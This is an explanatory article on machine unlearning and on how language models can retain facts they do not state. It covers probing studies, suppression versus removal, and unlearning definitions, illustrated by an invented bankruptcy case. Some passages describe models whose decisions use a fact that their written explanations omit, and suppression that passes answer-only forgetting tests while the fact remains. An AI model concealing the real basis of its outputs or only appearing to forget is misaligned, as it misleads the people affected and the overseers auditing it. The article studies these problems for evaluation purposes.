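# What a language model knows but does not say: retained information, suppressed outputs and the demand to forget

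## Holding a fact, using it and stating it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, much of it copied from the web, and it can then answer questions, translate, summarise and write code. The collection usually contains private details about ordinary people, some of whom ask developers to make a model forget something about them. Publishers and regulators make similar demands, and a research field called machine unlearning has developed in response. But a model can stop giving an answer and still hold the information behind it.

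In an invented case, Nora Tessling ran a small bakery that failed in 2009. She went bankrupt, and the local newspaper printed a short notice naming her. Years later a web crawler copied the notice into the training data of a language model. Tessling has long since paid her debts and works as a bookkeeper. She asks the developer to make the model forget the bankruptcy.

### From training text to output

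A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that fix how it turns an input into an output. They start out random. At each training step the software takes a stretch of real text, computes how probable the current weights make each actual next token, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the real text more probable. The probability of a whole text is the product of these next-token probabilities, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out:

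$$p(\text{text})=\prod_{t} p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t}).$$

Here $x_{t+1}$ is the next token and $x_{\le t}$ is all the text before it. Training increases the product across the corpus. A training pass over the Tessling notice makes "bankrupt" a little more likely after "In 2009 Nora Tessling went" by adjusting many weights that the model also uses for bakeries, surnames and English grammar. The procedure has no step that stores the notice in a particular place.

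When a user types a prompt, the model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list at a given layer is the hidden state. Each layer adds to it, in the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026):

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}.$$

The attention term (MHA) brings in information from other tokens in the prompt, and the feed-forward term (FFN) does further computation on each token's own list. After the last layer $L$, the model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

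$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t})=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)\big).$$

The software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

A model can hold a fact but almost never state it, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose "In 2009 Nora Tessling went" has only three possible continuations, with logits of 6 for "bankrupt", 4 for "abroad" and 3 for "missing". Softmax raises *e* to each logit and divides by the total, so "bankrupt" gets 84% of the probability. If we subtract 6 from its logit just before the softmax, its share drops to about 1%. Users will then almost never see the word, even though every weight and every hidden state up to that point is unchanged.

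### Why there is no record to delete

A bank can check that a customer's row has been deleted from its database, but a language model has no row for Tessling. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes factual storage as distributed but partly localisable. It cites work by Meng and colleagues, who traced the internal computations on which recall of a fact depends. They found that a few feed-forward modules in the middle layers mattered disproportionately for a fact such as the Eiffel Tower's location. Meng and colleagues argue strongly for localisation, writing that factual associations correspond to "localized, directly-editable computations" (quoted in the survey *Memory in Large Language Models*, 2025).

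Their editing method, ROME, overwrites a chosen fact, but the weight matrix it changes also holds other facts, and the method has no explicit mechanism for protecting them. A successor, MEMIT, can write thousands of facts in one pass, but the model's behaviour on unrelated matters drifts as batches of edits accumulate. So researchers can locate much of the computation that recalls a fact, and change the result, without finding an entry that belongs to that fact alone. An overwritten fact may also remain in the model. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) cites work that recovered supposedly deleted facts from hidden states or by rephrasing the question.

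### Four conditions

If the training data never included the notice or any other mention of the bankruptcy, the fact is absent from the model. The model might still answer "yes" when someone asks whether Tessling went bankrupt, since small businesses often fail, but a lucky guess is not evidence that it holds the fact. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, deliberately built models that lacked certain facts. Kaleem invented 156 people, assigned each a birth city from a list of twelve, and further trained two small language models with and without the facts about 48 of the people. The models trained without those facts named the right city for these 48 people 2 to 6% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing.

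A fact can also be encoded but not retrieved. It is encoded if some stated method can recover it from the model's weights or internal activity, whether or not the model ever outputs it. In Tessling's case, the model might supply the bankruptcy when a user pastes in the opening lines of the newspaper notice, but give a vague or wrong reply when the user asks what became of her bakery.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, produced this condition experimentally. They trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then trained them a little further on questions and answers about half of these people and tested them on the rest. With a single biography per person, the models memorised the text but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly (a figure from the companion paper, also titled *Physics of Language Models*, 2023). With five differently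 worded biographies per person and the sentences shuffled, accuracy rose above 96%. Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the reason with probes, small separate models trained to read information from hidden states. After training on varied text, a person's details could be read from the hidden states at the person's name, where a question can retrieve them. After training on a single wording, the details were spread across the other words of the biography. A notice that a newspaper printed once closely resembles the single-wording case.

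The gap is not confined to small laboratory models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They wrote $g(q)$ for the share of correct answers to a question $q$ over repeated attempts. A fact $f$ counts as encoded if

$$\exists\, q\in\mathcal{E}_f:\; g(q)>0.5,$$

where $\mathcal{E}_f$ contains two tasks that supply the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. It counts as known if

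$$\forall\, q\in Q_f:\; g(q)>0.5,$$

where $Q_f$ contains four ordinary questions, in two wordings and two directions (where did Oasis play their first gig, and which band played its first gig there). One success under heavy prompting is enough for encoding, while knowing requires success every way round. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, yet without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. When models built for such reasoning could write it out first, they recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts they had otherwise missed. All this concerns encyclopedia facts. A notice in a local paper is far more obscure, and the same models might hold nothing at all about a real Tessling.

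Tessling should worry most about the case in which the model retrieves the fact and uses it without stating it. A lender asks the model to score loan applicants. When the model processes Tessling's name, its hidden states come to encode her bankruptcy and it gives her a lower score, but its written explanation mentions only her short time in her current job. Here, "uses" means that removing the bankruptcy from the hidden states, while changing nothing else, would change the score. A fact can be encoded without being used, since a probe may read it from a hidden state even if no later computation draws on it.

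Finally, the model may state, or express, the fact, meaning that the fact appears in the visible output or is likely to appear given the output probabilities. The probabilities matter because one harmless answer doesn't show that other answers will be harmless. If the model has a 30% chance of mentioning the bankruptcy, about three in ten users will read about it.

Except for absence, each of these conditions depends on the prompt as well as the model. With the same weights, a model may fail to retrieve the bankruptcy under one prompt, use it without stating it under another and state it under a third.

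### What "choosing" can mean

People often describe a model as choosing not to say something. A precise version of this description, which doesn't assume that the model has intentions, is that the model could produce the answer but a mechanism sensitive to the content stops it. Training may have built this mechanism into the weights, or the developer may have added it outside the model, for example as an output filter.

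Mere failure to retrieve a fact lacks the second element, as a comparison with another fact shows. Suppose the same newspaper had also reported, just as briefly, that Tessling won a baking prize. If a mechanism blocks statements about bankruptcies, the model can still mention the prize. If the model simply can't retrieve what one short notice contained, it will probably fail to mention the prize too. Extra context or more reasoning would then help with both facts, because neither is blocked.

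A filter that blocks every output containing Tessling's name responds to the name and not to the bankruptcy, so it would behave identically on a model that had never seen the notice. But if a learned refusal is triggered by hidden states that encode the bankruptcy, the refusal uses the fact, because the fact makes a causal difference to the output. A model that refuses in this way is in the third condition, used but not stated, even if it never marks down a loan application.

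A model that is blocked from stating a fact can give much the same answers as a model that never learned it. Kaleem also built models of the blocked kind. They first learned the birth cities, and then Kaleem froze their lower layers and trained only the upper ones to stop producing the answers. The lower layers still computed exactly the same hidden states as before, so the facts were still in the models. Kaleem compared these models with the never-taught ones using AUROC, a score on which 0.5 means a test cannot tell two models apart and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Tests based on the models' answers to questions, including paraphrased ones, scored between 0.51 and 0.58. Tests of the models' internals and of how quickly they relearned the facts scored between 0.65 and 1.00.

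The full output probabilities revealed more than the answers did. In the smaller model, GPT-2, the never-taught version gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9, while the two blocked versions gave it −46 and −28. A lack of information about a person would not explain ranking that person's real birthplace so far below other cities. General damage from the extra training can cause part of such drops, but they would be expected from a mechanism acting against the answer and not from a failure to retrieve it.

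Philosophers have long had a similar dispute about belief. Some hold that believing something means having a representation of it stored and ready for use, while others hold that it means being disposed to act and speak as though it were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who believes that Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet. This case is a problem for anyone who defines belief by outward behaviour alone. Many philosophers who favour the dispositional view now also count private episodes, such as silent inner speech.

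Philosophers also disagree about whether preventing a disposition from showing removes it or only masks it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a fragile glass wrapped in packing material that keeps it from breaking when struck. Many philosophers hold that the glass is still disposed to break when struck and that the packing merely masks the disposition. Choi and Gundersen hold that it is disposed only to break when struck *without the packing*. Both sides agree that the glass would break if it were unwrapped and struck. If a filter similarly kept a model from revealing Tessling's bankruptcy, the masking view would be that the model is still disposed to reveal it. On Choi and Gundersen's view, the model would have lost that disposition and be disposed only to reveal the bankruptcy without the filter.

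### What machine unlearning means

Machine unlearning has a formal definition that avoids the vocabulary of knowing and saying. Let $D$ be the training data and $F\subset D$ the forget set, the examples whose influence the model is supposed to lose. The retrained reference is the model that training from scratch on $D\setminus F$ would have produced. Training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights, so the definition compares distributions over models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, write $\Theta'$ for the model after unlearning, $\Theta_R$ for the retrained reference and $\mathcal{L}$ for a distribution. Exact unlearning requires $\mathcal{L}(\Theta')=\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$. Approximate unlearning requires only that the two be close, for some chosen measure of distance and some tolerance $\tau$:

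$$\operatorname{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big)\le\tau.$$

A popular version comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much one record may affect a result. For every set $S$ of possible models, it demands

$$\Pr[\Theta'\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta_R\in S]+\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[\Theta_R\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta'\in S]+\delta.$$

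The unlearned model passes any test with about the same probability as the retrained model. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, the two probabilities differ by a factor of at most about 1.1.

The definition is about the influence of $F$, so its results may surprise Tessling. If a trade gazette elsewhere in the data also reports her bankruptcy, the retrained reference may state it, and a correctly unlearned model should then be able to state it too. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that a retrained model can also get a deleted example right by generalising from similar ones. That is unlikely for one baker's bankruptcy, which is hard to guess from anything else.

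Unlearning also requires someone to find the forget set $F$. Jha, Allouah and Khatua (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, studied requests to stop a model reproducing songs and books, where the person making the request can't know which documents, quotations or near-copies among trillions of tokens support the output. Choosing the forget set by searching for matching text often suppressed the output only weakly. Choosing it with the evaluation in mind blocked the requested passages almost completely but also damaged other content.

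How strict the definition is also depends on the choice of distance, which Yoon and colleagues allow to compare either weights or behaviour. Kaleem's blocked models would pass under a distance that compares only answers to a fixed list of questions, even though they still contain the facts.

Much of the work called unlearning does not aim at this target. Yoon and colleagues list methods that make particular answers less likely, scramble hidden states, overwrite facts, train refusals or filter the running system. Most of these are meant to enforce a policy about what the model should output. An instruction such as "Forget how to help with bombs" does not specify a set of training documents, and someone has to decide how much ordinary chemistry it covers. Benchmarks, the shared tests on which researchers compare methods, encourage this approach when they score forgetting as failure to answer.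 A model that refuses everything scores very well on such a test, although the retrained reference might have answered some of the questions. Two widely used benchmarks, RWKU and WMDP, include no retrained reference. TOFU does, but several later papers that used TOFU left it out.

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for methods that meet the retraining standard and call the rest suppression, editing, alignment and so on. Their best argument is that a model can keep an ability after it stops reproducing the examples that taught it. Suppose a developer trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to unlearn it. The model could refuse every problem in the forget set and still be better at mathematics for having trained on them. They answer the objection that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model for comparison by saying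 that researchers can name a substitute for the retrained model or claim less. They would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if each qualifier came with a definite guarantee.

Triantafillou and colleagues draw a similar distinction to the proposal's but reverse the terms. They call the retraining standard "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, including examples that nobody put in the forget set. In their terms, deleting the newspaper notice's influence is untraining, but Tessling needs unlearning if she wants the bankruptcy removed wherever the data mention it. The two coincide when the forget set already contains every mention.

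Researchers even disagree about how to classify individual methods. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) classifies them by whether their designers meant to remove knowledge or only to suppress its effects. It counts gradient ascent, which trains a model to give the forgotten text a lower probability, as removal. Yoon and colleagues count it as suppression, because it acts on output probabilities and carries no general guarantee of matching the retrained reference. Classifying methods by that guarantee is more useful to Tessling, since she can't tell from a method's purpose whether it worked. Ren and colleagues themselves cite findings that many methods meant for removal may function as suppression.

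## Measuring knowledge that does not reach the output

Testing whether a method removed a fact or only suppressed it requires a way to measure information that a model never states. Kaleem's blocked models showed that answers alone are not enough. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used the same scale to measure what a model encodes and what it expresses, and found a large difference between the two in ordinary models that had not been made to forget anything.

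### Knowledge as the ranking of answers

A single reply is weak evidence of what information a model contains. The reply can change with the wording of the question or how the software picks tokens, and a model that outputs "NYC" may still rate "New York City" as wrong. Gekhman and colleagues therefore score many possible answers to a question and check whether the correct ones rank above the incorrect ones.

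Let $q$ be a question and $S$ a function that uses information from the model to give each answer a score. Let $\Omega$ contain every pair made up of one correct answer $a$ and one plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$. The model's knowledge, relative to $S$, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

$$K_q=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{I}\big(S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde a)\big).$$

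The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The full definition averages $K_q$ over different wordings of the question. If the inequality holds for every pair, the model has full knowledge of the fact relative to $S$.

Suppose the question is what happened to Nora Tessling in 2009, and there are five candidate answers with these invented scores:

| Answer | Correct? | External score | Internal score |
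|---|---|---|---|
| She moved abroad | no | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| She went bankrupt | yes | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| She was declared bankrupt | yes | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| She remarried | no | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| She retired | no | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Two correct answers and three wrong ones make six pairs. The external score puts both correct answers above "remarried" and "retired" but below "moved abroad", so it ranks four pairs correctly and $K_q$ is 0.67. The internal score ranks all six correctly, so its $K_q$ is 1, which is 50% higher in relative terms.

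External scores may use only the model's token probabilities, while internal scores may also use its hidden states. On this definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average $K$ than every external score, by a margin too large to be noise.

### How a probe is trained

The internal score in *Inside-Out* comes from a probe. The researchers run a question and a candidate answer through the model, record the hidden state $h$ at one layer, and compute

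$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights as long as $h$, $b$ is a single number, and $p$ is the probe's estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for answers labelled correct and low for answers labelled wrong, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. The researchers then test the probe on examples that were not used in training. The probe is linear, meaning that it can only take a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, so it can do little computation of its own.

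Researchers had used such probes to study truthfulness before. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on hidden states to detect false statements. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that the signal is strongest at the tokens that carry the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, a probe at that position separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.75 for the best score based on logits. When the researchers used the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions for which the model had shown no preference for the right answer.

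A probe that sorts single statements into right and wrong may be detecting only uncertainty. A model can encode that "She moved abroad" is doubtful without encoding what happened. Ranking many answers to the same question is a harder test, because general doubt about the question affects all of them.

Gekhman and colleagues trained their probes on 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one sampled at a high temperature (a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common). If they had collected right and wrong answers to all questions, most right answers would have come from questions whose answers the model knew, and most wrong ones from questions whose answers it didn't. The probes could then have learned to recognise familiar questions, which doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same question. The researchers trained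 one probe per layer and kept the layer that did best on a separate set of questions.

### Results in three open models

The study tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 test questions. The questions asked who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician or who wrote a book. Each has only one correct answer, which is hard to guess. For every question the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, added the true answer if the model had not produced it, and had another language model grade the candidates.

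They compared the probe with three external scores. The first is the probability that the model generates the answer, and the second adjusts that probability for the answer's length. For the third, P(True), they showed the model the question with a proposed answer and measured the probability it assigned to the verdict "correct".

The probe beat all three external scores in each of the 12 combinations of model and question type. Its average $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best external score, a gap equivalent to, for example, ranking 70% of the pairs correctly instead of 50%. The gap averaged 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, and nobody has established why. P(True) was always the best external score, and it accounts for Llama's small gap. These models are evidently better at checking a given answer than at producing it.

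Strictly, the definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but the study tried only three, and a better one might narrow the gap. The researchers also tried only one kind of internal score, so a better one might widen the gap.

One question in the study was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. Of eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the generation probability ranked three correctly and P(True) ranked five. The probe ranked all eight correctly and put "Volvo Buses" first, although the model had not generated that answer once in 1,000 attempts. But the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465, and it gave the other correct answer, "Volvo", 0.080, slightly above the 0.065 for "BMW Group". Used as a true-or-false classifier with a cut-off of 0.5, it would have rejected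 both correct answers. "Full knowledge" in this study means that every correct answer scores above every wrong one, so it can coexist with low confidence.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the model never produced the right answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate once the researchers added it to the candidates. That share fell to 7.2% when they counted only questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

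Luck should explain only a small part of this result for the marriage questions, unless many of them had far fewer candidates than average. A random score would put the true answer first fairly often if there were only four or five candidates, but the grading data for these questions contain roughly 200 candidates per question on average.

### What this means for repeated sampling

A common way to get better results from a model is to sample many answers and pick the best. This can only work if the right answer turns up. If the model produces it with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in $k$ attempts is

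$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p$ at one in 100,000, a thousand attempts give a chance of about 1%, and it takes roughly 69,000 attempts to reach 50%.

Gekhman and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses when its knowledge does not reach the output. Taking the most probable token at each step gave 21.2% correct answers on average. Using the probe to choose the best of 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. When they added the true answer to the samples wherever the model had failed to generate it, the probe's choices were correct 32.0% of the time. Most of the possible improvement was therefore lost because the model almost never generated the correct answers that the probe would have chosen.

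The same arithmetic limits what a privacy test can show. If a developer asked a model about Tessling a thousand times and never saw the word "bankrupt", the model might still encode the bankruptcy, and a different prompt might reveal it.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without writing out their reasoning first. They sampled up to 100 answers per question in each mode. In every case, reasoning raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer, and it nearly doubled that share for Qwen3-32B on one set of factual questions. Most of these questions needed no chain of deductions, so reasoning mainly helped the models retrieve facts.

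Part of the benefit of reasoning came from extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on the first attempt still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Related facts that the model wrote down while reasoning also helped. A short list of these facts, with any statement of the answer removed, recovered most of the benefit even with reasoning switched off.

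Further training can have a similar effect. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, can make a model reliably state facts that it used to state only rarely. The training adds no new knowledge, but the model has to produce the right answer occasionally for there to be anything to reward. An answer that doesn't appear in 1,000 samples would rarely earn a reward.

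Calderon and colleagues suggest instead that hidden knowledge can be accessed from outside the model, given the right context. They relied only on behavioural evidence, so they could include models whose hidden states are not public. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages, nearly as many as the 99.5% from popular ones. But without reasoning, it could recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Models also had trouble producing the answer when a question reversed the order in which the source text gave a fact, yet they could pick the same answer from a list. This fits the finding in *Inside-Out* that P(True) did better than generation.

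The two readings are compatible, since a probe can find a fact that one prompt fails to bring out but another might. Someone who wants a fact removed has more reason to worry if Calderon and colleagues are right, because users can change a prompt but most can't read hidden states.

### Does the probe find the answer or supply it?

The main objection to probing is that the probe, itself a trained model, may learn the task on its own. With enough capacity and data, it can do so from almost any detailed input, and its success is then weak evidence of what the language model computed.

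Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects information in the model or the probe's own learning. They were studying whether ELMo, an older language model, encodes parts of speech. For comparison, they built a control task in which they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the tags are random, the probe has to memorise them. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

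A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A larger probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random tags, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The larger probe could have memorised most of what it needed, so the similar scores on the real task don't show that the two probes are equally informative.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe, since hidden states may themselves make such labels easy to learn. Researchers still use control tasks, often designed around a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controlled for a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning, which probes could use as a shortcut. It shuffled the real labels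 among states at the same position, so the control probes could still use that shortcut. All 50 of the main probes still did better than their controls.

Gekhman and colleagues reported no control task with random labels. They dealt with memorisation by making sure that no test question appeared in the training set. For marriages, they also made sure that no person named in a training question was the answer to a test question, because if A is married to B, the answer to "Who is A married to?" also reveals the answer to "Who is B married to?" Memorising the 2,000 training facts would therefore not help the probe on the test. The probe also performed almost as well with half as much training data. This evidence answers at least the simple form of the objection that the probe supplied the facts.

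The probe may still have learned something that merely tends to accompany truth, most obviously likelihood, since true statements are often more probable. To reduce this risk, the researchers took the wrong answers in the training data from the model's own samples. The probe could have rejected made-up answers just for being improbable. Likelihood and correctness were still connected in the training data, because the correct answer was always the model's first choice. But a probe that only measured likelihood would rank an answer the model never generates near the bottom, and this probe ranked such an answer first in 9% of questions.

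It is harder to rule out that the form of the answers affected the probe's scores. The true answers that the researchers added were proper names from a database, while the sampled candidates included oddities such as "BMW engines". A probe that gave tidy names higher scores would sometimes favour the true answer because of its form, though this wouldn't explain why "Volvo Buses" scored higher than "BMW".

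Tests on other probes justify such worries. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) warns that a supposed truth probe may track likelihood, the beliefs of a character the model is playing, or compliance with instructions, and introduces datasets in which each of these conflicts with truth. Probes also transfer badly between kinds of truth. Orgad and colleagues found that probes moved to new tasks rarely did better than scores from the logits. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, but one trained on an unusual form of lying scored about 0.28 on other kinds of true and false statements, well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Probes trained on all the kinds together did well. *Inside-Out* trained and tested on the same four types of question, which avoids the problem of transfer but limits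 its result to facts of those types.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues go further in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025). They argue that hidden states mostly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored associations, including false ones, and reveal little about whether its output is true. This is a serious problem for anyone building a lie detector, but it matters less to Tessling, who wants the association between her name and the bankruptcy removed whether or not the model represents it as true.

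### How much of the gap is really hidden

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) is the most direct challenge to claims of hidden knowledge. The researchers asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether the conclusion followed from the premises in 1,200 logic problems, half of which had valid conclusions. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%, yet a probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

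Most of that information had already reached the logits. The difference between the logits for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89. The difference was larger for valid conclusions but positive for both groups, so the model always answered "yes". Changing only the cut-off raised accuracy to 81%. The probe's advantage over the logits was 0.076, and only 0.008 in a model with 8 billion parameters.

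A misplaced cut-off can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, however, because $K$ depends only on the order of the scores, and adding the same amount to all of them leaves that order unchanged. P(True) was also computed from only the two possible verdicts, so it orders answers exactly as the difference between the verdicts' logits would, and the probe still beat it. The disagreement is about the size of the remainder, which may depend on the task. Villuri and colleagues used synthetic logic and navigation problems, with models of at most 8 billion parameters, while *Inside-Out* used questions about obscure facts. Its three models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it can't show whether its gap would also close in larger ones.

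Their other warning applies more widely. When they had models write out conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. The models' errors were often unfinished fragments, which anyone could spot without examining the model's internals. A list of short names offers fewer such clues, and the problem is not universal. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that a baseline built from words and lengths could not account for its probe results.

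A probe may also succeed by picking up information in the question itself. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on a different model's hidden states did about as well as probes on the model's own. The models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, agreeing on about 80% of the factual ones, so either model's states could be used for the prediction. On questions that only one of two models answered correctly, probes on a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. The trends were the same when the researchers added Qwen3-32B. So some of the information is specific to the model, but much less than the raw probe scores suggest.

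*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence closest to Tessling's case. It studied OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, so it could pick out entities whose names appear exactly once in the corpus. The smallest model answered 54% of multiple-choice questions about these entities correctly, where guessing would give 25%, while a linear probe scored 84%. In the largest model, accuracy rose to 68% and the probe's score stayed at 84%.

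Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to facts that the models hold but fail to retrieve, and conclude that this gap narrows as models grow. But they warn that the two numbers measure different things and can't be compared directly. Their probe also separates right answers from wrong ones across questions, so it may partly be detecting uncertainty, a possibility that *Inside-Out* was designed to exclude. The result does support the more modest conclusion that a single mention can be enough for a model to beat guessing, so one newspaper notice could leave a trace.

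A probe returns a score for any statement, even when the model holds no relevant information. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this with a probe with a separate category for statements about which the model has no knowledge. Without one, a middling score for "Nora Tessling went bankrupt" could reflect weak evidence in the model or none at all.

### A gap that nobody imposed

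*Inside-Out* studied publicly available models as their developers released them. Nobody had trained them to withhold the facts being tested, such as which company made a bus or who wrote an obscure book, and no filter screened their answers. The gap between their knowledge and their output seems to be a by-product of how models learn facts and turn them into text.

A model can fail to state a fact it has retained even if nobody trained it to withhold that fact. Such failures differ from deliberate silence, but studies of deliberate silence need them as a baseline. Suppose a developer trains a model to stop mentioning Tessling's bankruptcy, and a probe then finds the fact in its hidden states. This alone doesn't show that the training suppressed anything, since the model might have failed to state the fact beforehand. The developer needs to compare the trained model with the same model before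 the change and, ideally, with a model that never saw the bankruptcy notice, using the same probe method and questions for each.

A good ranking also does not show that the model uses the fact, for instance when it scores Tessling's loan application. To find out, researchers have to alter the hidden state and see whether the score changes.

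## Testing whether an encoded fact is used

The last layer gives the simplest example of information that a probe can read but that has no effect on the output. Suppose a probe reads Tessling's bankruptcy from how far the final hidden state $h$ extends along some direction $v$. Moving $h$ a distance $a$ along $v$ changes the logits, if we ignore normalisation, by

$$W_U(h+av)-W_Uh=a\,W_Uv.$$

If the entries of $W_Uv$ are nearly equal, every token's logit rises or falls by about the same amount, and the softmax probabilities barely change. Training doesn't prevent this, because it rewards good predictions and has no step that removes information the predictions don't need.

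### Removing a feature

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT, an older model that predicts words from the text on both sides, uses grammatical information such as parts of speech. They began with an ordinary linear probe. Its weights $w$ mark a direction in the hidden state, and subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along this direction gives

$$h'=h-\frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w.$$

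Since $w\cdot h'=0$ for every hidden state, the probe now gives the same output for all of them. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so the researchers trained one on the cleaned states, removed what it found, and repeated this until a new probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the cleaned states to BERT's word-prediction layer and measured how many words it still predicted correctly.

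Any damage to a hidden state can hurt predictions, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. These are some of their results, in per cent:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Words right before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
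| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 11.4 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Removing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, far more than the random removal did. When the researchers gave the correct labels back and retrained the prediction step, accuracy recovered fully, which suggests that the missing labels were enough to explain the loss. Information about where phrases start was also easy to decode, but removing it did not lower accuracy. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy barely correlated with importance for prediction.

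The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret. Elazar and colleagues count these relations as important, but the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden state, and removing 738 random dimensions did nearly as much damage. Giving the labels back restored accuracy only to 73.8%, so the procedure had evidently removed other information too.

A drop in performance therefore shows that the output depends on something in the removed directions, which may also encode information that is only correlated with the property. If most of the bankrupt people in a probe's training data had also changed careers, removing "bankruptcy" from the model's hidden states for Tessling might raise her loan score by removing information about her career change.

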